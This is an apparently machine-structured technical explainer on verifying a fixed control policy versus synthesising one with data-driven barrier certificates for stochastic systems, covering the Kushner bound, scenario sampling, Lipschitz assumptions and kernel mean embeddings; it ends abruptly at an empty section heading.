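# Verifying a fixed policy from data with barrier certificates, and how this differs from synthesising a new policy

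## The two problems and the certificate they share

A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a non-negative number to every state of a dynamical system, chosen so that the numbers prove an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Engineers use barrier certificates to check controlled machines, such as cars and robots, whose motion is partly random. The proof long required the equations of motion, but in the 2020s several groups have computed certificates from recorded motion instead. The difficulty of that computation depends heavily on whether the rule that controls the machine is already fixed or the computation has to find it too.

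### Two problem statements

The setting has few parts. The state x collects the numbers that describe the system at one moment. The input u is whatever the controller may choose, and the noise w is whatever nobody chooses. Time runs in steps, and a function f gives the next state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),

with a fresh, independent draw of the noise at each step from one fixed distribution. A policy π picks the input from the current state, u_t = π(x_t). Once π is in place the next state depends only on the current state and the noise, and the combination of system and policy is the closed-loop system.

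Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, illustrate this with a car overtaking another car. The state has three components: the lengthwise and sideways position relative to the other car, and the heading angle. A neural network, trained to pass without touching the other car or the sides of the road, supplies the steering input. Small Gaussian noise disturbs all three components at every step. The manoeuvre begins in an initial set X₀, and the roadsides and the space around the leading car make up the unsafe set X_u. A run is safe if it starts in X₀ and stays out of X_u up to step T, the horizon.

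With random noise, safety is usually a probability that depends on the starting state, rather than a yes or no answer. The useful figure is the lowest probability across the starting states. In *LUCID*, a paper on a software tool for this kind of checking, Casablanca, Schön and colleagues therefore aim for a single lower bound that holds for every starting state in X₀.

In both problems, f and the noise distribution are unknown, and the only evidence is a set of N recorded transitions.

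- **Verification.** Given a policy π, find a number p such that the closed-loop system has a safety probability of at least p, with confidence at least 1 − ρ over the random draw of the data.
- **Synthesis.** Find a policy π and a number p together, such that the same statement holds.

Schön and colleagues state the synthesis problem and treat verification as the special case in which the policy is given. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, state verification for a system with no input. The two verification problems are the same, because substituting π(x) for u leaves a function of x and w alone. Verification therefore needs data on pairs of a state and its successor under the given policy, while synthesis needs triples of state, input and successor. The inputs in those triples have to vary, because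 a log in which one policy made every choice holds no direct evidence about what any other choice would have done.

Both papers assume that the transitions are independent. In practice, this means placing the system in a randomly drawn state, observing it for one step, and then repeating the process from a new randomly drawn state. This is easy to do in a simulator but hard with a car on a public road.

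The policies here do not change with time. Over a finite horizon, the safest policy may well depend on how many steps remain, since a move that is too risky with fifty steps left can be harmless with one. Schön and colleagues leave out time-dependent policies for simplicity. They only need to meet a threshold p, not reach the maximum, and a time-invariant policy may be enough for that.

### The barrier conditions and the bound

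A barrier certificate for a closed-loop system is a function B with B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere that satisfies three conditions, for some constants η (at least 0 and below 1) and c ≥ 0:

- the initial condition: B(x) ≤ η for every x in X₀;
- the unsafe condition: B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in X_u;
- the drift condition: E[B(x⁺) | x] − B(x) ≤ c for every state x,

where x⁺ is the next state and E the expected value over the noise. B starts low, it is high wherever there is danger, and on average it climbs by no more than c per step. If such a function exists, then

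safety probability ≥ 1 − (η + cT).

Schön and colleagues credit this bound to Kushner (1967), in *Stochastic stability and control*. The proof is short. Take any starting state x₀ in X₀, follow the run from there, and freeze it at the moment it first enters the unsafe set, if it ever does. Write Y_t for the value of B along this frozen run. While the run is still moving, the drift condition limits the expected rise of Y to c per step, and a frozen run does not rise at all. After T steps, therefore,

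E[Y_T] ≤ B(x₀) + cT ≤ η + cT.

Every run that has entered the unsafe set by step T has Y_T ≥ 1, because B is at least 1 on that set, and every other run has Y_T ≥ 0. The expected value of Y_T is therefore at least the probability of entering by step T, so that probability is at most η + cT. Since x₀ was arbitrary, the bound holds for the whole initial set.

This argument does not depend on the form of f, the shape of the noise or what is inside the policy, so it applies equally to a neural network with millions of weights and a single multiplication. However, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) stress in the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that for nonlinear systems, a failed search for a certificate permits no conclusion about safety, because the system may be dangerous or the search may have looked among the wrong functions.

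The term cT weakens the guarantee as the horizon grows. If the drift condition holds with c = 0, so that B never rises on average, the bound is 1 − η even over an unlimited horizon. Schön and colleagues remark that certificates with c > 0 are generally easier to find, and for some systems they are the only useful kind. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a system may have a tiny but fixed chance of jumping into the unsafe set at every step. It will then eventually enter that set with probability 1, so no certificate with c = 0 and η < 1 can exist.

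The same bound appears in the papers with a different scaling. Salamati and colleagues require B ≤ 1 on the initial set and B ≥ λ on the unsafe set, for some λ > 1, and obtain the bound 1 − (1 + cT)/λ. Dividing their B and c by λ gives the version above, with η = 1/λ.

### Where the certificates came from

Kushner (1966), in *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems*, had already bounded the probability that a function of a random process exceeds a given level within a finite time. He adapted Lyapunov's method, which proves that a system settles down by finding a function that decreases along its motion, without solving for the motion itself.

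In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* took the term "barrier certificate" from earlier work on testing nonlinear models against data and applied it to safety. The paper considered systems with known equations and no probabilities, but allowed for unknown disturbances. Its certificate is a function B of the system's state that is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. B does not increase along the motion at any point where B = 0, so no trajectory that starts in the initial set can reach the unsafe set. Almost every earlier method had computed, exactly or approximately, the set of all states the system could reach, which a certificate makes unnecessary.

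If the requirement that a barrier certificate B not increase applies only where B = 0, the average of two certificates may not be a certificate, so the standard methods of convex optimisation do not apply. If the requirement applies everywhere, the average is always a certificate, and convex optimisation can be used to search for one directly. However, this requirement is stricter, and some safe systems will fail it.

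The probabilistic version followed in December 2004. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* gave an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set, rather than a proof that the system never reaches it. The 2007 journal article *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* brought the two settings together.

### A worked example

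The example system has one state variable, x, which evolves as x⁺ = x + u + w. The noise w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so a typical disturbance is about 0.1. The policy u = −0.5x gives the closed-loop system x⁺ = 0.5x + w, so apart from the noise, the distance to zero halves at each step. Runs start with |x| ≤ 0.5, the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 0.9, and the horizon is T = 5.

A natural first guess at a certificate is a parabola, B(x) = x²/0.81. The divisor makes B equal to 1 exactly at the edge of the unsafe set. On the initial set B is at most 0.25/0.81, so η ≈ 0.309. For the drift condition, the expected value of (0.5x + w)² is 0.25x² + 0.01, and so

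E[B(x⁺) | x] − B(x) = (0.01 − 0.75x²)/0.81.

This is largest at x = 0, which gives c ≈ 0.0123. The bound is 1 − (0.309 + 5 × 0.0123), or about 63%.

The fourth power gives a better bound. With B(x) = x⁴/0.6561, the unsafe condition again holds with equality at the edge, and η falls to about 0.095. The expected value of (0.5x + w)⁴ is 0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003. Subtracting x⁴ leaves an expression with a maximum of 0.00036 at x² = 0.008. Dividing this maximum by 0.6561 gives c ≈ 0.00055 and a bound of about 90%. The same calculation with the eighth power gives a bound of 99%.

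| Certificate | η | c | Bound, T = 5 | Bound, T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/0.81 | 0.309 | 0.0123 | 63.0% | 50.6% |
| x⁴/0.6561 | 0.095 | 0.00055 | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| x⁸/0.4305 | 0.009 | 0.00001 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The true safety probability is the same in every row, practically 100%. From the worst starting point, x = 0.5, the first step lands on average at 0.25, so the noise would have to exceed six and a half standard deviations to carry the state to 0.9. Later steps are even safer, and the chance of failure within five steps is below one in ten billion.

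The parabola's 63% bound is mostly a result of choosing a parabola and has little to do with the system. The parabola rises too gently, so a run that starts at 0.5, where it is in no danger, already has 31% of the value that marks the unsafe region, and the proof has to count that as risk. Higher powers reduce this problem because they stay flat in the middle and rise steeply near the edge. This works only up to a point, because very high powers of Gaussian noise have enormous averages and c begins to grow again. All three bounds are true, but they differ in conservatism, the gap between a certified bound and the true value. The parabola's bound also falls quickly as T grows, reaching zero by T = 56.

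Casablanca and colleagues use this closed-loop system as their running example, with the state limited to the interval from −1 to 1 and T = 15. Their method uses sampled transitions and not the equation. It returned a certificate with η = 0.006 and c = 0.004, which gives a bound of 93.07%. This is better than the bound from the fourth-power certificate, which is derived from the equation, but worse than the bound from the eighth-power one. Nearly all of the loss comes from the drift, since fifteen steps at 0.004 lower the bound by six percentage points, while the initial set lowers it by less than one. The learned c is about seven times that of the fourth-power certificate.

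### One condition, with and without a free input

When the policy is given, the drift condition reads: for every state x,

E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] − B(x) ≤ c.

When the policy is still open, it reads: for every state x there is an input u such that

E[B(f(x, u, w))] − B(x) ≤ c.

The initial and unsafe conditions are the same in both cases. A function that satisfies the version with the free input is a control barrier certificate, and it defines a policy that chooses, at each state, one of the inputs that satisfy the condition. The literature uses these terms loosely. Casablanca and colleagues write their definition with the free input and then replace it with π(x), since their tool so far handles only given policies. Many authors also call the search for B alone "synthesis", even when there is no policy to find.

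In the example, if we keep B(x) = x²/0.81 and c = 0.01/0.81 but no longer require u = −0.5x, the condition becomes (x + u)² ≤ x². Any input that leaves x + u no further from zero than x satisfies it. That includes the old policy u = −0.5x, but also u = −x, which cancels the state, and u = 0, which does nothing. The certified bound is 63% for all three. Yet over five steps from x = 0.5, the system stays out of the unsafe set with a probability between 92% and 97% under u = 0, and practically 100% under u = −0.5x. The certificate therefore gives a lower bound on the safety of each policy, but it is a poor guide to which policy is better.

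In this example, B was fixed and only u had to be found. A real synthesis problem requires finding both at once, and this joint search generally lacks the convexity that makes searching for B alone manageable.

In both problems, unknown equations matter only in the drift condition, where the function f and the noise distribution enter through the expected value. The initial condition involves B and the set X₀, and the designer chooses both the set and the form of B, so checking it takes no knowledge of how the system moves. The same is true of the unsafe condition. Salamati and colleagues write the whole verification problem as five families of constraints, and the unknown dynamics appear in only one. The data therefore need to supply only the average value of B one step later, for each state and, if the policy is open, for each input.

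### Confidence is not safety probability

A certificate computed from data comes with two percentages, a lower bound on the probability of safety and a confidence in that bound. Suppose the overtaking car's true safety probability is 94%, which nobody knows, and 1,000 laboratories each record their own transitions and run the same verification method at 99% confidence. Because their data differ, one laboratory might get a bound of 90%, another 87% and a third 91%. These bounds are all correct, because the true probability is higher than each of them. A laboratory whose data made the car look safer than it is might get 96%, which would be false. At 99% confidence, we should expect no more than about ten of the 1,000 laboratories to get a false bound. Salamati and colleagues explain confidence in the same way, as a limit on the share of repeated runs, each on fresh data, that produce a wrong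 bound.

If a laboratory announced a safety probability of at least 90% and its bound is correct, it should expect at most 100 of 1,000 overtaking manoeuvres to enter the unsafe set. The 90% concerns noise on the road after certification, while the 99% confidence concerns the random sampling of data before it. A longer horizon lowers the safety probability but does not affect the confidence. More data can raise the confidence or tighten the bound, but it does not change how safe the car is. The symbols are easy to confuse because Schön and colleagues write ρ for the permitted chance of a wrong bound, while Salamati and colleagues write β for that and ρ for the permitted chance of an unsafe run.

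### Fitting a model first, or not

Earlier barrier methods need a precise model of the system, and *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) gives this as the reason for turning to data. There are two ways to use the data, which Samari and colleagues call indirect and direct.

An indirect method fits a model to the data and then treats the model as the system. In the scalar example, this means estimating the factor 0.5 and the noise variance, then repeating the calculation above. Every model-based technique becomes available, but the fit leaves some error. If the estimated variance is 0.008 and the true variance is 0.01, the parabola appears to satisfy the drift condition with c ≈ 0.0099, and the calculation returns 64.2% when the conditions support only 63.0%. The error is harmless here because the true percentage is much higher, but the 64.2%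 is no longer proven. Repairing the proof requires a bound on the distance between the model and the system, which Samari and colleagues consider hard to quantify. They also find that identification works well mainly for linear systems and particular classes of nonlinear ones.

A direct method skips the model and uses the recorded transitions in the drift condition itself. It has no identification error to account for, but it must still establish the drift condition at every state from data that cover only finitely many. The distinction between the two approaches is also not sharp, since an estimate of the next-step average for a large class of functions B already contains much of what a model would.

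Data alone is not enough for either problem, because an unknown system could in principle do anything between two recorded states. Schön and colleagues state that formal reasoning about unknown dynamics requires some added information about how regular those dynamics are. They assume a limit on how complicated the dynamics may be, measured within a chosen class of functions. Salamati and colleagues instead rely on known Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change from one state to the next.

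## Certifying from sampled constraints

The scenario approach is one way to establish the drift condition at every state from finitely many transitions. Calafiore and Campi introduced it in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006). It imposes a condition at randomly drawn points and bounds how often the condition can fail elsewhere. Salamati and colleagues (*Automatica*, 2024) use it to verify a closed-loop system with a fixed policy.

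### One constraint for every state

They take B to be a polynomial of a fixed degree, so the search is for its coefficients. The other unknowns are the permitted rise c and, in their scaling, the level λ that B must reach on the unsafe set. The user names in advance the bound p that the certificate should prove. One last unknown, K, measures the worst violation of any condition, and the problem is to make K as small as possible subject to

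- −B(x) ≤ K for every state x;
- B(x) − 1 ≤ K for every x in X₀;
- λ − B(x) ≤ K for every x in X_u;
- E[B(x⁺) | x] − B(x) − c ≤ K for every state x;
- (1 + cT)/(1 − p) − λ ≤ K.

If the smallest K is zero or negative, B is a barrier certificate and the safety probability is at least p. If K is negative, every condition holds with a margin, which later has to cover the states between the samples. This margin cannot exceed 0.5, because the first two constraints force B to lie between −K and 1 + K on the initial set, which is impossible if K is below −0.5.

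Each constraint is linear in the unknowns because B is a sum of coefficients times known powers of x, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The problem is therefore convex, but it has infinitely many constraints because they must hold for every x. Specialists call such a problem a robust convex program.

### From every state to sampled states

Salamati and colleagues draw N states at random (uniformly, in their examples) and keep only the constraints at those states. This leaves a scenario program with finitely many constraints, which standard software can solve.

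The expected value in the drift constraint is still unknown. To estimate it, they start the system N̂ times from the same sampled state and average B over the N̂ next states. They then add a small allowance δ to the left side of the drift constraint, in case the average came out too low. Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how far a random quantity strays from its mean, gives the number of repeats. If the variance of B(x⁺) is at most M at every state, an average of N̂ values is off by more than δ with a probability of at most M/(N̂δ²). To keep this below a chosen β_s, the user needs

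N̂ ≥ M/(δ²β_s).

The bound M is an assumption. When the noise is added to the next state, M follows from limits on the size of f and on the moments of the noise, so the user must know something about both.

The number of repeats can be large even for a simple system. In the earlier example, x⁺ = 0.5x + w with B(x) = x²/0.81 and states between −1 and 1, the variance of B(x⁺) is at most 0.0156. B therefore typically varies by about 0.12 after one step from the edge of that range, ten times the drift of 0.012 that the certificate has to allow for. An allowance of δ = 0.005 loosens the bound by 2.5 percentage points over five steps. With this δ and β_s = 0.005, each sampled state needs about 125,000 repeats, which is practical only in a simulator.

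### From sampled states to the states between them

Suppose the scenario program returns a certificate with optimal value K\*. The certificate satisfies every sampled constraint at that level, but some unsampled states may violate one. Let α be the probability that a newly drawn state does so. With confidence 1 − β, α is no larger than the solution of

Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(N−i) = β, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

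where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, and d is the number of unknowns: the coefficients of B plus K, λ and c. The left side is the probability that N random draws land fewer than d times in a region of probability α. More unknowns give the program more freedom to fit the sample, so it needs more samples for the same α.

A small α is not enough for safety. The violating states could all lie in a small region that every run passes through, or in which the system stays for many steps. A Lipschitz constant L for the left sides of the constraints removes this possibility:

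1. Suppose that at some state a constraint exceeds the level K\* by an amount v.
2. The left side changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the constraint also exceeds K\* at every state closer than v/L.
3. Let G(r) be the smallest probability that the sampling distribution gives to a ball of radius r around any state. The violating states then have a probability of at least G(v/L).
4. Their total probability is at most α, so v is at most L·G⁻¹(α).

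If K\* + L·G⁻¹(α) ≤ 0, the margin covers the worst possible violation, so the conditions hold at every state. Salamati and colleagues take this link between the sampled and the full problem from a 2014 theorem by Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros. They obtain a final confidence of 1 − 3β − β_s, where β is multiplied by three because they apply the Lipschitz argument separately on three regions.

The sample size follows from the same condition. For uniform sampling from a box of volume V in n dimensions, G(r) = a·rⁿ/V, where a is the volume of a ball of radius 1 divided by 2ⁿ, since at a corner of the box only that fraction of a ball lies inside. The largest admissible α is therefore a(|K\*|/L)ⁿ/V, and N must be the smallest number for which the sum above, at this α, is at most β. For small α, this is approximately

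N ≈ κ · (V/a) · (L/|K\*|)ⁿ,

where κ depends only on d and β. The number of state variables, n, is in the exponent because the samples have to leave no ball of radius |K\*|/L unvisited, and the number of such balls that fit in a box multiplies with every added dimension.

### Three rooms and a car

The main verification example of Salamati and colleagues has three connected rooms, each with a temperature between 17 and 30 °C. The rooms start between 17 and 18 °C, temperatures from 29 °C up are unsafe, and the horizon is three steps of five minutes. With N = 6 million sampled states and N̂ = 400 repeats from each, or 2.4 billion transitions in all, a quadratic certificate reached K\* = −0.46. The largest possible α was 4.36 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a ball of radius 0.26 °C. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, the constraint values could rise by at most 0.39 between samples, which is less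 than the margin of 0.46. The certificate therefore guaranteed a safety probability of at least 0.80 with 99% confidence, and the computation took about five minutes.

The true probability is practically 1. The equations contain no heater, the air outside is at 10 °C and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 °C, so the rooms cool down and cannot realistically warm by eleven degrees in a quarter of an hour. Even when Salamati and colleagues used the equations in the search, they proved a lower bound of only 0.875. Most of the gap between the sample-based bound and the true probability therefore comes from the quadratic form of the certificate, and the remaining 7.5 percentage points come from using samples in place of the model.

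Their second example is a simplified model of a BMW 320i with a fixed steering angle, travelling at 5 metres per second. They again used 6 million states, this time with 3,000 repeats each, and proved with 90% confidence that the car stays in its lane for 0.3 seconds with a probability of at least 0.80. The condition held by a margin of only 0.01.

Both systems have three state variables, and by the formula, the method quickly becomes impractical with more. The counts below are for different numbers of rooms, with the same Lipschitz constant, margin and β as in the three-room example.

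| Rooms | Sampled states needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 700 |
| 2 | about 47,000 |
| 3 | about 3.8 million |
| 4 | about 350 million |
| 6 | about 3.6 trillion |

Each state also needs its 400 repeats. A higher safety bound p requires more samples, because λ must be at least 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the minimum λ from 5 to 100, which would make a certificate of the same shape about twenty times as steep. In three dimensions, it would need roughly 8,000 times as many samples.

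*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) questions the averaging step. Chebyshev's inequality applies to one average of one function chosen beforehand. The scenario program relies on millions of averages and uses them to choose B, so the inequality doesn't automatically cover that B. If each of 6 million averages may be wrong with a probability of 0.005, the expected number of wrong ones could be as high as 30,000. Dividing β_s among the states would close that part of the gap, but it would take 2.4 billion repeats per state instead of 400. In the room example the gap is harmless, because the noise is Gaussian and δ is at least 14 standard deviations of the average. However, someone who knows only a bound on the variance can't use that argument, and the method was designed for that situation.

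### Fewer samples by judging afterwards

In the method above, the user has to choose N before knowing how large the margin will be. Salamati and Zamani offered an alternative in a second paper in 2022, *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates: A Wait-and-Judge Approach*. The user solves the scenario program with any number of samples and then counts the support constraints, which are those whose removal would change the optimum. This count determines α, and fewer support constraints give a smaller α. If the margin is at least L times the n-th root of α, the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the user needs more data.

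Their test system is a pair of connected water tanks with two state variables. They report proving a safety probability of 0.90 with 99% confidence from 70,000 sampled states, where the earlier method needed 1,337,297. This nineteenfold saving is incorrect. With N = 70,000, β = 0.009 and the ten support constraints they assume, solving their equation for α gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, but they print 0.67 × 10⁻⁴. With the larger value, the worst violation is 0.21, which exceeds the margin of 0.1065. Between 270,000 and 290,000 samples would be enough.

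This comparison also makes the earlier method look worse than necessary. Salamati and Zamani ran it with a tolerance of 0.04, although the margin turned out to be 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.1, its formula requires about 214,000 samples. The practical advantage of wait-and-judge in this example is that users don't have to guess the margin in advance.

A variant from the same year uses repetitive scenario design, which Wu and colleagues also list among the ways to reduce the number of samples. The user solves a scenario program that is too small to give a guarantee by itself, tests the solution on fresh samples, and starts again with new data if the test fails. Testing a certificate at a state takes one evaluation, while adding that state to the optimisation makes the problem larger. The method therefore mainly reduces the size of the optimisation, and it needs extra samples for testing. Neither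 variant removes n from the exponent as long as the proof has to cover every state between the samples.

### Whole trajectories as samples

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, avoid the exponent by proving a weaker result. Their continuous-time systems have no noise, so only the starting state is random. Each sample is a whole trajectory from a randomly drawn starting state. The certificate is a neural network that must be at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. Along a trajectory, it must rise too slowly to climb from its highest value on the initial set to its lowest value on the unsafe set within the time horizon.

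The training algorithm records which trajectories shaped the network. These form a compression set, meaning that training on them alone would have produced the same network. If the set is small compared with the total number of trajectories, the network also meets the certificate's conditions on many trajectories that were not needed to train it. Rickard and colleagues compute a risk level from the size of the set and the total number of trajectories. With the chosen confidence, the probability that a new trajectory breaks the certificate's conditions is no higher than this level. The formula does not depend on the dimension of the state, although a more complicated system may well lead to a larger compression set.

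On a model of a jet engine with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave a risk of about 1.5% with 99% confidence, after an average of 367 seconds of computation. An earlier method, which samples pairs of successive states and uses the same kind of Lipschitz argument as Salamati and colleagues, needed 257,149 pairs and 5,123 seconds. The sample counts are not directly comparable, since each trajectory contains many states. For a system with four state variables, Rickard and colleagues calculate that the earlier method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples even for negligible confidence. Their own method gave a risk of 21% with 99.999% confidence from 100 trajectories.

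In exchange, they give up the claim about every starting state, which the earlier method's result does cover if it is correct. With a risk of 1.5%, every run from some group of starting states can be unsafe, as long as the sampling distribution rarely produces those states. If the machine later starts from them more often than it did in the data, the 1.5% no longer applies. The weaker guarantee still makes sense when part of the initial set is unsafe, since no certificate can then cover the whole set.

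The 1.5% bound on the share of unsafe trajectories is also not especially tight. If 1,000 independent test runs all stay safe, simple counting gives 99% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of runs are unsafe. Unlike counting, the network also provides a function of the state, which Rickard and colleagues hope to use later to design controllers.

### Known dynamics and unknown noise

An engineer often knows a machine's equations well but has only recordings of the wind or sensor errors that disturb it. Wu and colleagues study this case, assuming that f is known and the noise is bounded. Because f is known, they can calculate the effect of each of M recorded noise values at every state. This leaves no gaps between sampled states, so they need no Lipschitz constant. Their results are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that, with a chosen confidence, the failure probability is below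 a chosen level.

Their first method uses a function h with the opposite sign convention. It is zero or negative outside the safe set, and the certified region consists of the safe states where h is positive. For each recorded noise value and every safe state, h after the step must be at least γ times h before it, with γ between 0 and 1, so none of the recorded values can push the system out of the certified region. For functions h that are linear in their m coefficients, they prove that

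M ≥ (2/q)(ln(1/δ) + m)

noise samples are enough for the following statement, where δ now stands for the permitted chance of a wrong result: with confidence 1 − δ, the system stays in the region for k steps with a probability of at least (1 − q)ᵏ, from every state in the region. A polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients. With q = 0.001 and 99% confidence, about 39,000 noise samples give a bound of 95% over 50 steps. The state dimension matters only through m, which for a fixed degree grows polynomially and not exponentially.

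The paper also derives a bound from the VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a class of functions can separate data. This bound covers functions h that are not linear in their coefficients, but it requires about 825,000 samples for the same figures and applies only to a single step from a state fixed in advance.

Over an unlimited horizon, (1 − q)ᵏ falls to zero for any q above zero. This limit comes from the data, because a finite recording can't rule out a rare gust, and even a rare gust will eventually occur. Safety for all time would follow if h met its condition for every possible noise value. To prove that h does, the user has to know the set of possible values, and Wu and colleagues warn that even then the requirement may be too strict for any useful h to meet.

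Requiring the condition for every recorded value is strict, because one extreme value can make it fail. The second method returns to the drift condition and constrains only the average of h over the recorded values, plus an allowance for error. This is less demanding and faster to compute. But for general nonlinear systems, the guarantee again covers only one step from one state fixed in advance. A real run moves through states that were not fixed in advance, so the usual argument over T steps does not apply. Wu and colleagues obtain a result for several steps only for piecewise linear systems with additive noise, where the error of the average is the same at every state.

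### Can anyone know the Lipschitz constant?

Wu and colleagues also point out that the earlier scenario methods for systems with noise all require the user to know certain constants beforehand. The left side of the drift constraint contains f, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the unknown system. No finite set of transitions can establish this constant, because the behaviour may change abruptly in a region that no sample hit, such as a narrow strip of ice on a road. The constant also depends on the policy. A neural network can react sharply to small changes of state, and a policy that switches between two inputs at a threshold can make the next state jump, in which case no Lipschitz constant exists.

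One option is to derive a safe value for the constant from physical limits. Salamati and colleagues do this for quadratic certificates and added noise, using upper bounds on the size of the state, f and the derivatives of f. The constant also depends on the coefficients of B, which aren't known before the search, so they cap the coefficients first and raise the cap if the search fails.

*Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, a 2021 conference paper, illustrates how much such caution can increase the required sample size. It verifies a given heating controller for one room over 15 minutes, using 1,018,779 sampled states and 4,445 repeats from each to establish a safety probability of at least 0.9 with 99% confidence. The assumed limits gave a Lipschitz constant, L, of 2,160, about 700 times the certificate's maximum slope of 3.1. The required number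 of sampled states is proportional to L when there is one state variable, so the excess multiplies that number by 700; with three state variables, the same excess would multiply it by 343 million. The conference formula also omits the width of the temperature range, 13 degrees, which the journal version includes and which would multiply the count by 13.

The constant can also be estimated from data. The method computes the slope of the drift expression between many pairs of sampled states, records the largest slope in each batch, fits a distribution with an upper end point to these maxima, and takes that end point as the estimate. Salamati and colleagues obtained 1.5 for the three rooms this way, and Rickard and colleagues use the same technique for their constants. The estimate may be good, but it isn't a proven upper bound, and the stated 99% confidence doesn't account for the chance that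 it is too low.

In the room example, the constant of 1.5 is too low for the theorem as stated. The theorem requires a constant that is valid for all the constraints, including those on B alone, and the printed certificate has a slope of about 4.7 where all three rooms are at 30 °C. The value of 1.5 is high enough for the drift expression, whose slope stays below 1, but confirming this requires knowing the room equations. The remaining constraints involve only B and sets that the user has chosen, so anyone can check them directly, without samples, and the certificate appears to satisfy them.

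The last option is to do without the Lipschitz constant and accept a weaker guarantee. If only states are sampled, that guarantee is very weak, because a small share of violating states does not determine how often a run visits them. Sampling whole trajectories solves this by counting violations per run. In continuous time, Rickard and colleagues still need Lipschitz constants to cover the moments between recordings, but the correction is proportional to the longest time gap, so recording more often reduces it with modest extra effort. The single-step results of Wu and colleagues do not need the constant when f is known. To extend their average-based method to every state of a general nonlinear system, however, they propose covering the safe set with finitely many small regions and assuming Lipschitz continuity within each.

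## Estimating the next step with kernels

The scenario approach treats each sampled state separately and restarts the system there hundreds of times. Kernel methods pool the observations instead. If two states are close, a successor of one is also evidence about the other, so a single successor per state can be enough. Schön and colleagues base their certificates on this idea. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates and Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2024), an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, gives the same statistical argument for systems without a free input.

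### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two states are. The usual choice is the squared exponential kernel, which for one state variable is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

As a function of x′, this is a bump centred at x. Its height is σ_f², and the lengthscale ℓ sets its width.

Adding up bumps with different centres and coefficients produces other functions, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(zᵢ, x). These sums and their limits form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of k. Functions in a Hilbert space have an inner product, which works like the dot product of two vectors. For two bumps it equals the kernel value at their centres, ⟨k(z, ·), k(z′, ·)⟩ = k(z, z′), and linearity extends this rule to all sums. It follows that

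⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = Σ aᵢk(zᵢ, x) = f(x),

so the inner product with the bump at x gives the value of f at x. This is the reproducing property.

The norm ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩ measures how complicated f is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. Applied to f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(x, ·) − k(x′, ·)⟩, this gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · σ_f|x − x′|/ℓ.

A function that changes quickly therefore has a large norm, and a bound on the norm also gives a Lipschitz constant. The two assumptions have different forms, but for the squared exponential kernel, assuming a bound on the norm is stronger than assuming a Lipschitz constant, although Schön and colleagues present kernels as a way to avoid the Lipschitz assumption.

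### The average as an inner product

The next state x⁺ is random, so the bump centred at it, k₊(x⁺, ·), is random too. (The subscript marks the kernel for next states, which may differ from the kernel k for present ones.) Averaging this bump over the noise gives the conditional mean embedding,

μ(x) = E[k₊(x⁺, ·) | x].

For each state x, μ(x) is a function in the space of k₊. If B lies in the same space, the reproducing property and the linearity of averages give

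⟨B, μ(x)⟩ = E[⟨B, k₊(x⁺, ·)⟩ | x] = E[B(x⁺) | x].

The unknown term in the drift condition is the average value of B at the next state. The embedding μ gives this average for every B in the kernel's function space, so μ can be estimated once, before a certificate is chosen.

### From observations to weights

Suppose first that B is fixed, and let g(x) be the average to be estimated. The data are N transitions from xᵢ to xᵢ⁺, so the observed values are bᵢ = B(xᵢ⁺). Ridge regression looks for a function g in the space of k that fits these values without becoming too complicated, by minimising

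(1/N) Σ (bᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + λ‖g‖².

The constant λ > 0 sets the price of complexity. The best g is a sum of bumps centred at the sampled states, g(x) = Σ aⱼk(xⱼ, x), because any part of g that is orthogonal to those bumps adds to the norm and changes nothing at the samples. Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The problem is then to minimise

(1/N)|b − Ka|² + λaᵀKa

over the coefficients a. Setting the derivative to zero gives (K + NλI)a = b, where I is the identity matrix. With k(x) for the column of values k(xᵢ, x), the estimate is

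g(x) = w(x)ᵀb, where w(x)ᵀ = k(x)ᵀ(K + NλI)⁻¹.

The estimated average of B is therefore a weighted sum of the values of B at the observed successors. The weights depend on x and on where the samples lie, but not on B.

*Optimal Learning Rates for Regularized Conditional Mean Embedding* (Li, Mollenhauer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same regression with the whole bump k₊(xᵢ⁺, ·) in place of the number bᵢ. This estimates the embedding itself, μ̂(x) = Σ wᵢ(x)k₊(xᵢ⁺, ·), with the same weights. The weights do not depend on B, so the estimated drift is linear in the coefficients of B. The next section uses this linearity to turn the search into a linear program. The slowest step is inverting the matrix, which takes time proportional to N³. Schön and colleagues use N = 1,000.

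### Two observations by hand

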